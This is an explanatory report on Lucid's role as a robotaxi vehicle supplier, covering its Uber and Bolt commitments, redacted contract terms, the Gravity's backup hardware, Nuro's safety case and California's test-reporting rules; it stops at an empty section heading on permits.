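# Lucid as a robotaxi supplier: the 2026 Uber and Bolt deals

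## Lucid's business and how robotaxi companies divide the work

Lucid Group is a small American maker of luxury electric cars. It is based in Newark, California, assembles its vehicles in Arizona and Saudi Arabia, and trades on the Nasdaq. Since the summer of 2025, it has also sought customers among companies that want to run robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver.

Lucid (2026) announced in April 2026 that Uber, the American ride-hailing company, had raised its purchase commitment to at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles. A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy a minimum number, subject to the contract's conditions. Browning (2026), in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*, reported in September that Bolt, a ride-hailing company active in more than 850 cities across 50 countries, plans to put at least 25,000 more on European roads.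 Bolt has not placed an order. As of early December 2026, no member of the public has paid for a ride in a driverless Lucid.

### The company, its owner and its chief executives

Lucid sells two models, the Air sedan and the large Gravity SUV. The passenger version of the Gravity starts at $81,750. Lucid also plans a family of smaller vehicles, called Midsize, which should start under $50,000 and go on sale in 2027.

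Lucid's problem is low sales volume. Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the company has burned through billions of dollars and struggled to raise sales of either model. According to Yahoo Finance's *Lucid Group Investor Day* (2026), Marc Winterhoff, then interim chief executive, told investors that the Air was the best-selling electric car in its luxury sedan segment in 2025, and third in that segment when combustion cars were included. But the segment is too narrow for that lead to bring in enough sales to fill a factory. Lucid aims to deliver up to about 100,000 vehicles a year in the medium term, a goal that depends on Midsize, according to Reuters' *Lucid sees positive cash flow late in decade with affordable model* (2026). The Uber and Bolt minimums total 60,000 vehicles, more than half of that annual goal, which Lucid has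 never reached.

Lucid can keep operating at low volume because it has the backing of its main owner and lender, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In April 2026 a PIF affiliate agreed to invest another $550 million and Uber another $200 million, bringing Uber's total to $500 million. Bloomberg's *Lucid Hires New CEO as PIF, Uber Commit Another $750 Million* (2026) describes PIF and Uber as Lucid's biggest backers. Uber is also Lucid's largest robotaxi customer.

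Lucid has changed chief executives twice since the start of 2025. Hetzner (2025), in *Resignation of Lucid Motors’ veteran CEO spooks investor fear*, reported that Peter Rawlinson, a former chief engineer of Tesla's Model S, left in February 2025. He had been both chief executive and chief technology officer. Winterhoff stood in as chief executive for more than a year. On 14 April 2026, the day of the enlarged Uber agreement, Lucid named Silvio Napoli to the job. Napoli had run Schindler, a Swiss elevator manufacturer that sells to builders and property owners rather than households. He needed a US work visa before he could start, and Lucid (2026) announced his start on 1 June. Winterhoff, who had presented the robotaxi strategy to investors in March, went back to being chief operating officer, and Napoli must now deliver that strategy.

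### What Level 4 means

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 4 the car drives without human help within a defined area and set of conditions.

A robotaxi needs different hardware as well as different software because nobody on board has to be ready to take the wheel. If the main brakes or power supply fail, the vehicle must still bring itself to a safe stop. A carmaker that wants to serve this market therefore needs an autonomy-ready vehicle, which has the mountings and the backup steering, braking and power that a Level 4 driving system requires.

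Limits on area and conditions, such as a map boundary, a top speed or certain kinds of weather, are equally part of the definition of Level 4. When Lucid, Uber and the self-driving company Nuro began tests with nobody at the wheel in November 2026, they limited the tests to Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, south of San Francisco. Good performance there does not show that a Level 4 car can drive in Houston or Madrid.

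Reaching Level 4 also doesn't prove that a taxi business works. More than 100 Gravitys with Nuro's system had spent most of 2026 on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston, each with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. Removing the supervisor brought the cars closer to being robotaxis, but they won't fully be robotaxis until they carry paying passengers, which the companies plan for the first quarter of 2027.

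### Four jobs in one service

Running a robotaxi service involves four jobs, and one company can do several of them.

1. Building the vehicle. The carmaker designs, certifies and assembles a car that a computer can steer and brake.
2. Supplying the driving system, meaning the sensors, computers and software that do the driving.
3. Owning and maintaining the fleet. The fleet owner buys the cars and bears their cost. Someone also has to charge, clean, repair, insure and park them.
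4. Finding passengers. This is the work of the ride-hailing app, which takes the booking, sets the fare and collects the money.

Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, do all four jobs themselves, although Zoox has also agreed to offer rides through Uber in certain cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, buys its vehicles from carmakers but has its own driving system and app. Lucid has taken on only the first job in both its programmes.

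In the Uber arrangement, Nuro supplies the self-driving system. The law firm O'Melveny, in its account of the original July 2025 agreement, describes a service in which Uber or its outside fleet partners own and operate the vehicles, which are available to passengers only through Uber. That description leaves unclear how many of the cars Uber itself will own.

The Bolt plan took longer to settle on driving software. When Bolt and Lucid announced the plan in September, they expected to use Hyperion, from the chipmaker Nvidia. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, explains that Hyperion is a shared set of computers and sensors that carmakers can pair with Nvidia's driving software or their own. Hyperion cannot drive a car by itself, and Bolt did not choose the software until 21 October, when it picked Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's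 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reported that Bolt and Nvidia will adapt the software to European roads together, beginning in Madrid in 2027 with cars that collect data and do not carry riders.

| Job | Uber arrangement | Bolt plan |
|---|---|---|
| Building the vehicle | Lucid: Gravity first, Midsize later | Lucid: Midsize, exact model not named |
| Supplying the driving system | Nuro | Nvidia: Alpamayo Stack software on Hyperion hardware |
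| Owning and maintaining the fleet | Uber or outside fleet partners | Bolt |
| Finding passengers | Uber, through its app | Bolt, through its app |

The Uber column is based on signed agreements and existing cars, while the Bolt column mostly describes plans. Midsize is not yet on sale, and Browning reports that Bolt "intends" to own and operate the fleet.

### Selling to enterprises as well as consumers

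Lucid set out its commercial strategy at an investor day in New York on 12 March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Lucid Investor Day Report* (2026) described the strategy as a departure from Lucid's position as a niche luxury manufacturer. In its release that day, Lucid (2026) said it would keep selling cars to private buyers, at lower prices and in larger numbers, and would add income from software, services, robotaxi partnerships and licensing its vehicle platform to other firms. The same Midsize platform would serve both sides of the business. By April Lucid was describing it as suited to "both consumers and enterprise use cases".

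WardsAuto reported that Lucid looked to its Midsize cars and cheaper drive units in the shorter term, and saw autonomous vehicles as the bigger opportunity over the longer term. Lucid's chief financial officer, Taoufiq Boussaid, tied near-term progress mainly to higher Gravity output, careful spending and a wider mix of revenue. Lucid also showed the Lunar, a concept for a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, but no customer has ordered it.

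According to RTTNews, Lucid executives believed that Midsize and autonomy together could expand the company's addressable market from $40 billion to $700 billion. An addressable market is the total that buyers spend in the markets a company could enter, so the figure is not a forecast of Lucid's sales. Any robotaxi fares it includes are an especially poor guide to those sales, because the fares go to other parties under both the Uber and Bolt deals.

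A carmaker with weak retail demand has good reasons to want fleet customers, mainly because they add volume. Factories, tooling and engineering cost much the same whether a company builds few cars or many. In a hypothetical example, fixed costs of $1 billion a year come to $50,000 per car if the company builds 20,000 cars a year, but only $10,000 if it builds 100,000. Lucid listed this effect, called fixed-cost absorption, among the main ways it expects Midsize to make it profitable. Fleet orders help in the same way as retail sales if the fleet cars share most of their parts and their production line with the retail ones.

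Fleet orders can also be more predictable than sales to private buyers, which vary with interest rates, incentives and fashion. Uber's original aim was 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles over six years, or roughly 3,300 a year on average. With a schedule like that, a carmaker can order parts and plan shifts well ahead. How much Lucid benefits depends on how firm the schedule is. Uber's commitment has conditions, and Lucid can't schedule production for Bolt's plan until it receives orders.

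Selling to private buyers also means paying for showrooms, advertising and discounts. Lucid's website has advertised a $2,000 "conquest" discount for owners of rival brands and a trade-in allowance of up to $5,000. InsideEVs, where Kothari writes, reported in November 2026 that Lucid was taking $15,000 off the Gravity for a limited time. One negotiation with Uber can replace thousands of individual sales. Some of the saving will be lost, since a large buyer will expect a lower price and may ask for costly changes to the car.

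### What the supplier gives up

Lucid earns money when it sells the car, while fares come in over the car's working life. If robotaxis turn out to be very profitable, most of that profit will go to the companies that hold the other three jobs. But ten thousand Gravitys at the retail starting price would cost $817.5 million before adding a driving system, and the fleet owner recovers that sum only if the cars stay busy. Lucid depends on its backers for cash and could hardly finance such a fleet, so its description of robotaxi partnerships as "capital-efficient" is fair in this respect.

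Lucid also gives up contact with riders, so it will have few ways to turn satisfied passengers into its own customers. Passengers will book a Lucid in the Uber app and sit in a cabin whose screens and controls follow Uber's design, which the partners first showed at the CES technology fair in January 2026, as eMove360 reported. In Europe, Bolt will set the requirements for the vehicle, the software, safety and the rider's experience.

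Lucid's weakest point is its bargaining power, because Uber and Bolt can both place later orders with other carmakers. Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* lists 14 companies working with Uber and Nvidia to bring robotaxis to Uber's app, including Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, all far larger carmakers than Lucid. Bolt has been working with Stellantis since December 2025, and Lambert notes that Lucid is only the first carmaker whose vehicles Bolt plans to equip with the Nvidia software.

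Uber has an exclusive arrangement to offer Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, but it will end in 2028 because Waymo plans to move those passengers to its own app. Waymo can leave because it has a driving system and another way to reach riders, while Lucid has neither for its robotaxis. Lucid has some protection because Uber has $500 million in the company and would lose if it failed. Nuro has also spent a year testing its system on the Gravity and would have to repeat part of that work on any other car. These are reasons for Uber to stay with Lucid through the first vehicles, but they matter less once several carmakers can offer a suitable car.

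### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

- July 2025: Lucid, Nuro and Uber announce their partnership, with an aim of 20,000 or more vehicles over six years.
- December 2025: Nuro begins tests on public roads, with a human supervisor in each car.
- January 2026: The three companies show the production-intent Gravity robotaxi at CES.
- February 2026: Lucid delivers the last of the test vehicles.
- 12 March 2026: Lucid presents its Midsize and robotaxi strategy at its investor day.
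- 14 April 2026: Uber raises its purchase commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles, and Lucid names Napoli as chief executive.
- May 2026: California gives Nuro a permit to test the Gravity without a driver, according to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*.
- 1 June 2026: Napoli takes office.
- August 2026: News emerges that the Cosmos, the first Midsize vehicle, has slipped from 2026 to 2027.
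- 17 September 2026: Lucid and Bolt announce their plan for at least 25,000 vehicles in Europe.
- 21 October 2026: Bolt chooses Nvidia's driving software.
- 24 November 2026: Lucid, Nuro and Uber announce the first tests on public roads with no human supervisor, and put the start of paid rides in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2026.

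## The Uber agreement for 35,000 vehicles

Uber's purchase commitment comes from two vehicle production agreements with Lucid. The first, dated 16 July 2025, covers a robotaxi version of the Gravity, and the second, dated 14 April 2026, covers a robotaxi version of Midsize. Lucid attached both to its 8-K reports, which American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose important events, but removed many of the commercial terms first.

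### The July 2025 agreement

According to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), Uber "and its designated fleet operators" agreed to buy at least 20,000 Gravitys fitted with hardware for autonomous driving. They have six years from the start of production, which the companies were targeting for late 2026. On the same day an Uber subsidiary agreed to buy $300 million of new Lucid shares.

The contract requires Uber to buy a minimum number of vehicles if Lucid meets its own obligations. The announcement that followed was less firm. On 17 July, Lucid (2025) said that Uber "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more vehicles in dozens of markets. That was a large number for Lucid, which expected to build 20,000 vehicles in all of 2025, according to iTiger's *Uber to Invest $300 Million in EV Maker Lucid as Part*.

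The contract requires Uber to take the first 10,000 of the 20,000 vehicles within an initial period, whose length Lucid redacted. Uber has the full six years to take the second 10,000 and can count certain other purchases towards them. Lucid also redacted the description of those purchases, but the companies' use of the clause in April 2026 shows that Midsize robotaxis qualify.

### How the total became 35,000

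Lucid (2026) reported that in the second agreement, Uber and its fleet operators committed to at least 25,000 Midsize vehicles over six years. Lucid aims to start building the robotaxi version in late 2028, about a year after the ordinary Midsize is due. The six years would then end in late 2034.

The two minimums add up to 45,000, but Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) puts the total at 35,000 because Uber can offset 10,000 of the Midsize vehicles against its Gravity order. Lucid does not state the resulting split, but it can be calculated by subtraction.

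| Minimum purchase | July 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Midsize | None | 25,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 35,000 |

The enlarged deal added 15,000 vehicles overall and halved the Gravity minimum. The companies had already allowed for such a swap in July 2025, so the lower minimum doesn't show that Uber had lost interest in the Gravity.

The Gravity figure could still change. The visible wording deducts vehicles that Uber has "purchased", which suggests that Uber might owe the other 10,000 Gravitys if it never bought a Midsize. But the same clause provides for an amendment to lower the minimum, and Lucid redacted what would trigger it. The companies have since also amended the second agreement. BamSEC's *Material Contracts* lists a one-page amendment among the attachments to one of Lucid's quarterly reports.

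The 35,000 vehicles average about 4,400 a year over the eight years from late 2026 to late 2034. At retail starting prices, they would cost roughly $2.1 billion, or $260 million a year. Lucid's estimated revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $280 million to $284 million, so on these assumptions the Uber order would add about one such quarter's revenue each year. The order could be worth more because Lucid also installs the sensors and computers, or less if Uber negotiated a discount.

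### Who buys and owns the cars

Uber does not have to buy all the cars itself. The July 2025 agreement defines a designated fleet operator as a company that Uber has authorised to buy the vehicles and offer robotaxi rides to users of Uber's platform. The agreement does not specify how many cars Uber must own. But only Uber signed the contract with Lucid, so if the fleet operators bought too few cars, Lucid's claim would be against Uber.

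This arrangement could let Uber build a large fleet without paying for all of it. But Uber must find companies willing to spend tens of thousands of dollars per car on a service that has not yet carried a paying passenger. If it can't, it will have to buy the cars itself or fall short of the minimum.

The July 2025 agreement also divides the other costs and duties:

- Lucid certifies that each car meets safety standards and obtains the permits to sell it and to let a human drive it on public roads. Lucid alone decides on recalls, and pays for the repairs.
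- Uber and Nuro obtain the permits for driverless operation.
- Uber makes sure that it or its fleet operators insure the cars.
- Nuro, under a separate contract with Lucid, supplies the specifications for the driving system and corrects faults that its software causes. If a fault arises only when the car and the software work together, the companies share responsibility according to their degree of fault.

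It is harder to tell who pays for repairs. Lucid's ordinary warranty for 2026 models covers most of the car for four years or 50,000 miles, and the battery and drivetrain for eight years or 100,000 miles, but it excludes taxis and ride-sharing vehicles. The companies changed some of the warranty's clauses for the robotaxis in an addendum, presumably including that exclusion, but Lucid redacted two pages of the changes. A busy taxi can cover 50,000 miles in about a year, so the redacted terms could greatly affect the fleet owner's costs.

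### Price and other redacted terms

The contract price of a Lucid robotaxi is not public, because the July 2025 agreement sets it with a formula in an exhibit that Lucid redacted in full. The companies also agreed on what happens if tariffs or commodity prices change, but Lucid redacted the effect on the price. The table lists the main gaps in the agreement.

| Subject | What the public text shows | What Lucid redacted |
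|---|---|---|
| Price | A formula sets the price of each vehicle | The formula and all the figures |
| Timing | Production was to start in 2026 | The exact target date, the deadline for the first 10,000 vehicles and the consequences of delay |
| Reductions | Uber can offset up to 10,000 vehicles | Two other grounds on which Uber may cut its minimum |
| Exclusivity | Lucid accepts restrictions for a limited time | What Lucid must not do, and for how long |
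| Engineering | Lucid will have one-off development costs | How the companies deal with those costs |
| Damages | The contract limits what each side can claim | The excluded kinds of loss and the maximum amount |
| Termination | Either side can end the contract for certain causes | The notice periods and the length of the contract |

The most important redactions are the two grounds for cutting the minimum, because without them nobody outside the companies can work out the smallest number of cars that Uber must buy. Lucid justifies every redaction by saying that the information is confidential and "not material", meaning that it would not matter to a reasonable investor. That is hard to accept for terms that could reduce the size of the order.

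### Why the cars may serve only Uber's app

Lucid (2025) announced in September 2025 that the robotaxis would operate exclusively on Uber's platform. Uber can enforce this because only Uber and the operators it designates to serve its users can order the cars under the contract. An operator that wanted to offer the cars through Lyft, Uber's main American rival, would not qualify.

Uber has commercial reasons to insist on exclusivity. It is helping to pay for the vehicle's development, and a rival app could otherwise use the vehicle without sharing the cost. A fleet owner free to change apps could also bargain for a larger share of the fare. Under exclusivity, the fleet owner depends on Uber for every booking, so the cars stand idle if Uber has too few riders in a city.

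Lucid has accepted limits too. The cars will carry Lucid badges, but Lucid may not market to Uber's customers in connection with the agreement unless the companies agree otherwise. The exclusivity clause also restricts Lucid for a period after Gravity robotaxi production starts, but the details are redacted. The clause could plausibly ban Lucid from selling robotaxis to Uber's competitors. If it does, the ban did not stop Lucid from announcing its plan with Bolt, which competes with Uber in Europe. The ban may not cover that sale, it may expire before Bolt's cars arrive, or Uber may have agreed to an exception.

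Uber has kept more freedom to buy from other suppliers. The visible text of the July 2025 agreement does not require it to buy robotaxis only from Lucid, and it signed the *Master Framework Agreement* (2026) with Rivian, another American electric vehicle maker, four weeks before enlarging the Lucid deal.

### What Uber gains from investing in Lucid and Nuro

Uber has bought Lucid shares twice. It bought the first $300 million worth in September 2025 at the average market price over the 30 trading days before the first contract. In April 2026, it bought another 24,038,462 shares at $8.32 each, for $200 million (Lucid, 2026). Uber generally may not sell either block for 18 months, until about March 2027 for the first and October 2027 for the second. By 6 October 2026, Lucid's shares had fallen to $4.16, half of what Uber paid per share in April.

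Both investments help pay for the vehicles Uber has ordered. Lucid earmarked the first for developing and building the Gravity robotaxi and for general corporate purposes, and the second for designing and developing the Midsize version. Spread over 35,000 vehicles, the $500 million comes to about $14,300 each. Uber also stands to gain if Lucid recovers, because it bought shares instead of paying a development fee.

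Uber's cash matters because Lucid has to spend well before Uber pays for any production cars. Under the July 2025 agreement, Lucid pays for the factory tooling and generally buys the parts, including the driving system's sensors and computers. Lucid, a small carmaker with heavy losses, might not have been able to take on that work without the cash.

Uber has worked with Nuro for longer than it has with Lucid. Uber and Nuro began working together on food delivery robots in 2022, iTiger reported, and a year later Nuro switched from building its own vehicles to developing driving software. Uber has also reportedly committed about $500 million to Nuro. The terms are less clear than those of its Lucid investment because Nuro is private and does not publish similar filings.

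It makes sense for Uber to back both companies. If it had financed only Lucid, a cash shortage at Nuro could have left Uber with cars that could not drive themselves. Together the two suppliers also give Uber a source of robotaxis that does not depend on Waymo or Tesla.

If the Lucid programme collapsed, Nuro would lose its main vehicle, which would also hurt Uber's investment in Nuro. As Lucid's share price falls, Uber's stake in Lucid is worth less, so Uber has less financial reason to be patient with the company.

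### What must happen before Uber pays for the last vehicle

Uber's minimum is a real obligation, but it depends on Lucid's performance over about eight years. For Uber to owe payment for the 35,000th vehicle, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Lucid starts producing the Gravity robotaxi, delivers Uber's orders on time and meets the agreed quality thresholds.
2. Lucid keeps building the ordinary Gravity for long enough to complete Uber's order. Lucid may stop at its own discretion. If it does, and cannot extend production for Uber, the rest of the Gravity minimum lapses.
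3. Lucid brings the ordinary Midsize to market and then starts building the robotaxi version, with late 2028 as the target.
4. Lucid keeps the ordinary Midsize in production and meets similar conditions on volume, quality and delivery for the robotaxi version, possibly until late 2034.
5. Lucid obtains and keeps the permits, licences or approvals needed for any Midsize robotaxis that Uber buys outside the United States.
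6. Uber and its fleet operators order the full number, without using any right to reduce it.
7. Both contracts stay in force. Under the first, either company can leave if the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, or goes bankrupt.

Lucid controls many of the conditions on this list, so Uber can fairly describe its promise as a commitment. Uber cannot be expected to pay for cars that arrive late or don't meet the specification. Still, every condition that Lucid misses gives Uber a chance to buy fewer cars or negotiate a lower price.

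The disclosed conditions do not require Nuro to succeed, so under those terms alone Uber could owe Lucid money for thousands of cars that are not permitted to drive themselves. Uber's lawyers probably considered this risk, and one of the redacted grounds for cutting the minimum may cover it. If so, the order also depends on Nuro, over which Lucid has little control.

### What Lucid could recover if Uber withdrew

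The visible text of the July 2025 agreement does not let Uber leave just because it changes its mind. It also contains no cancellation fee, though one could be in the redacted parts. If Uber refused to buy cars it was obliged to buy, it would be in breach of contract, and Lucid would have to prove its losses.

The dispute would go first to a joint committee of the two companies, then to one senior executive from each, and finally to a single private arbitrator in San Francisco. The arbitrator could award money but could not order Uber to take the cars. The proceedings would be confidential, so investors might learn little beyond what securities law required Lucid to disclose.

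California law governs the contract. Under American sales law, a seller can usually claim the difference between the contract price and the market price of the goods, or its lost profit if that difference would not cover the loss. For example, if Uber stopped 15,000 vehicles short and Lucid could prove a lost profit of $5,000 on each, Lucid's claim would be $75 million, well below the sales value of the cars. Lucid might recover less because the contract excludes some kinds of loss and caps damages. It redacted the details of both limits.

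Lucid would keep the $500 million from Uber's investments, since Uber received shares in return. It would be left with tooling and engineering designed for Uber's robotaxis, and perhaps with parts it had already bought. Lucid might be able to use some of these for another customer, but a car adapted to Nuro's system would need changes to work with a different system.

These remedies apply to the Gravity vehicles. The Midsize order comes under its own contract, so Lucid's rights there may be stronger or weaker.

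### Good execution or a bet on Midsize

When the companies announced the larger deal, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said Lucid and Nuro were "executing extremely well against our fast-moving shared roadmap". He added that Midsize offered a clearer route to better unit economics (the profit or loss on each vehicle). Lucid pointed to the road tests and said it had delivered all the test vehicles.

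Uber's decision to invest another $200 million is good evidence for this view, and stronger evidence of confidence than a statement in a press release. By then Uber had worked with Lucid for nine months and had seen far more of its engineering than outside investors could. It could have waited for the first paid rides before ordering more cars.

In August, Lucid (2026) reported that it had begun delivering production-validation Gravity vehicles, which manufacturers use to check a design and its production process before building in volume. However, the start of paid rides has slipped into 2027.

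The reason for caution is that 25,000 of the 35,000 vehicles, or 71 percent, belong to the Midsize family, which Lucid has not yet put into production. In August Midsize was still at the prototype stage and behind schedule, and the robotaxi version is due later still. Lucid's good work on the Gravity shows that it can adapt an existing car for Nuro's system, but not that it can launch a much cheaper car on time and build it in large numbers.

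Both accounts can be right, because they concern different vehicles. Uber probably enlarged the deal because it was pleased with the Gravity programme, and it placed the whole increase on Midsize because a cheaper car would suit a large fleet better. The order for 10,000 Gravitys is firmer, since Lucid already makes the car. The 25,000 Midsize vehicles are a conditional order for a future product, so Lucid should not plan its factories or finances as if Uber were certain to buy them all.

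## How a Gravity SUV becomes a driverless taxi

The Gravity robotaxi starts as an ordinary Gravity at AMP-1, Lucid's factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. Under the plan that Lucid, Nuro and Uber announced in July 2025, Lucid installs the sensors and computers on its assembly line. Nuro adds its software once Uber prepares the car for service. Until then, only a person can drive it. The Gravitys that Nuro has on the road in December 2026 are test vehicles, so the companies have not yet followed this sequence at scale.

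### The backup systems

An autonomy-ready vehicle needs backup steering, braking and power, which engineers call redundancy. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes how the Gravity provides it. Duplicate sensors measure the angle of the steering and the twisting force on it, and others measure pressure and position in the brakes. The braking system is "fail-operational", meaning it can still stop the car after a component breaks. NVIDIA's *A Force to Be Reckoned With*, which dates from Lucid's first presentation of the Gravity, adds that Lucid's cars have two separate power supply lines and a ring-shaped data network. If a cable breaks, messages can travel the other way round.

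Lucid had therefore designed much of this before it had a robotaxi customer. That supports finance chief Taoufiq Boussaid's explanation of why Uber chose such an expensive SUV. He told a UBS conference that Lucid already had "a fit-for-purpose car with a redundant architecture", InsideEVs reported. Lucid's account describes the design but gives no failure rates or test results, so it doesn't show how reliably the backups work.

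To slow the car, Nuro's software sends a target deceleration to Lucid's controllers, which divide the braking between the electric motors, which recover energy, and the hydraulic brakes. For example, if the car is travelling at 30 mph and the target is a loss of 2 metres per second every second, it stops in just under 7 seconds, after about 45 metres. If the battery is full and the motors can recover little energy, the hydraulic brakes provide more of the braking. Nuro's software sends the same target either way, so Nuro has less of Lucid's engineering to learn.

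The Gravity also keeps its steering wheel and driver's seat, so a mechanic can move it around a depot by hand.

### Sensors, computer and cabin

The driving system uses cameras, radar and solid-state lidar, according to CleanTechnica's *Look Out Tesla, There’s A New Robotaxi In Town*. Cameras recognise signs, traffic lights and lane markings. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and the solid-state kind has no spinning assembly to wear out. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog better than light does. The sensors cover 360 degrees around the car, and their views overlap, so one kind can partly make up for another.

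Nuro's software runs on a computer based on Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, part of the Hyperion range. Nvidia supplies computing hardware for both of Lucid's robotaxi programmes, but only the Bolt plan includes its driving software.

Lights on the roof unit, which the companies call a halo, display the rider's initials so that people can find the right car. The cabin seats up to six. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes an image released by Lucid that shows an on-screen message saying the car is waiting for pedestrians. Passengers can use the controls to contact support or ask the car to pull over. These features replace some of a driver's routine tasks, such as telling a passenger why the car has stopped.

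### Charging, cleaning and repairs

Oro Mobility, an affiliate of the car rental company Hertz, will handle the daily care of the cars in the Bay Area under an arrangement that Hertz and Uber announced on 30 April 2026. CleanTechnica quotes the companies' description of Oro's work as "charging, maintenance, repairs, cleaning, and depot staffing", which suggests that Oro is a contractor and doesn't own the cars. Faisal reports that Uber will own and operate the fleet, although the July 2025 agreement also lets outside fleet operators buy cars.

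Oro has so far managed only fleets with human drivers. It piloted this service for Uber in Atlanta in 2025 and has since expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Hertz itself has had trouble with a large electric fleet. In 2021 it announced plans to add 100,000 Teslas but reportedly bought only 35,000, which cost more to maintain than expected and lost value fast. A Gravity robotaxi could be harder still to repair, because even a light collision may damage or misalign its sensors.

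Uber has secured a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston with four megawatts of power and 40 fast chargers, according to InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market*. When every charger is in use, each car can draw 100 kilowatts. Kothari notes that the passenger Gravity can charge at up to 400 kilowatts and add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, so in a full depot the same distance would take up to about 45 minutes. The depot can still serve many cars if Uber staggers their visits, but the Gravity's fast charging will help less than its specification suggests. Lucid has not said how much range the robotaxi loses to the weight of its added equipment.

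### Nuro's safety case

Before the cars can carry the public without a driver, Nuro has to show that they are safe enough. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that the car can operate safely without a driver on certain streets, and divides it into narrower claims about the brakes, the software, the remote staff and so on. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can more easily find the weak ones. California now requires companies to prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations, under rules announced on 28 April in the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

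Nuro's evidence comes from simulation, closed courses and supervised driving. In simulation, engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times with small changes, such as a child stepping out slightly earlier or from behind a taller van, but the results are only as accurate as the simulated world. Lucid runs hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real components respond to a simulated drive, and cycles parts through extreme temperatures.

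Closed-course tests put the real car in staged hazards. Faisal reports that Nuro ran the Gravity without a driver at its Las Vegas course before trying this on public roads, and that the tests included encounters with pedestrians and other road users who failed to give way. Supervised driving then exposes the car to real traffic, but the supervisor steps in when something looks dangerous, so nobody sees what the car would have done next.

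Road miles alone could not prove the car safe, because serious crashes are rare. Around 40,000 Americans die in collisions each year, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its true death rate is below 3/*n*. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it beats the human average, which would take a hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night more than 11 years.

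Much of the evidence must therefore come from simulation and closed-course tests. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how closely Nuro's simulator matches real driving.

### The tests so far

Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025. People drove them manually for the first weeks, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Nuro began autonomous driving on public roads that December and states that a safety driver was on board. *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (Chowdhry, 2026) also describes supervised prototypes. CleanTechnica mistakenly calls the December drives unsupervised.

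In April 2026 a group of Uber employees began booking rides through the Uber app, with a safety operator still at the wheel, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. These rides tested things that driving without passengers does not, such as pick-up points and how passengers behave.

The exact size of the test fleet is uncertain. Uber said in October 2025 that it would grow to more than 100 cars within months, and the last test vehicles reportedly arrived in February 2026, but in May Nuro put the fleet at "nearly 100". The figure of more than 100, across the Bay Area and Houston, comes from the November announcement. The increase may be due to the production-validation cars that Lucid began delivering in August.

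The tests without a safety operator, announced on 24 November, began in four cities south of San Francisco, and the companies plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. Kothari reports that more than 100 Gravitys are part of this phase, though they may not all be on the road empty at once. In Houston, safety operators remain behind the wheel.

All the cars in the new phase have upgraded hardware and software. The upgrade presumably improves them but complicates the safety case, because Nuro gathered much of its supervised experience with the earlier version. Nuro must either show that the old results still apply or repeat the tests that the changes affect.

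### Miles, crashes and interventions

Kothari, GeekRadar and Faisal do not report how many miles the Gravitys have driven, how often supervisors took over, or how many crashes they have had. Without those figures, the number of cars and the length of the programme are of little use in judging safety.

State totals do not help much either. Companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, nearly half of them driverless, according to the California State Assembly. That year ended just before Nuro began autonomous road tests of the Gravity. Autonomous vehicle companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and they reported 927 in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. This total covers the whole industry, and crash rates cannot be calculated from it without each company's mileage.

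California has also stopped collecting counts of disengagements, the times the system or the test driver switched off the autonomous mode for safety reasons. Outsiders used this figure most often to compare test programmes, but it was easy to misread because cautious test drivers disengage more often than careless ones, and city centres produce more disengagements than quiet suburbs.

Under the April 2026 rules, companies with testing permits report these instead:

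- total miles travelled
- system failures in which a test driver had to take over
- cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away
- hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, defined as braking at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts the speed by 3 metres per second or more.

These reports, especially the third kind, should say more about how the Gravity behaves in traffic, because a car that avoids every collision can still block a fire engine. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, and the city's dispatchers were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

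Recalls are recorded separately, and even a small fleet can be recalled. Pony.ai, another self-driving company, recalled three test vehicles after a rounding error shut down its system and one of them hit a street sign. Lucid would decide on any recall of the Gravity.

### Which permits Nuro has and which it needs

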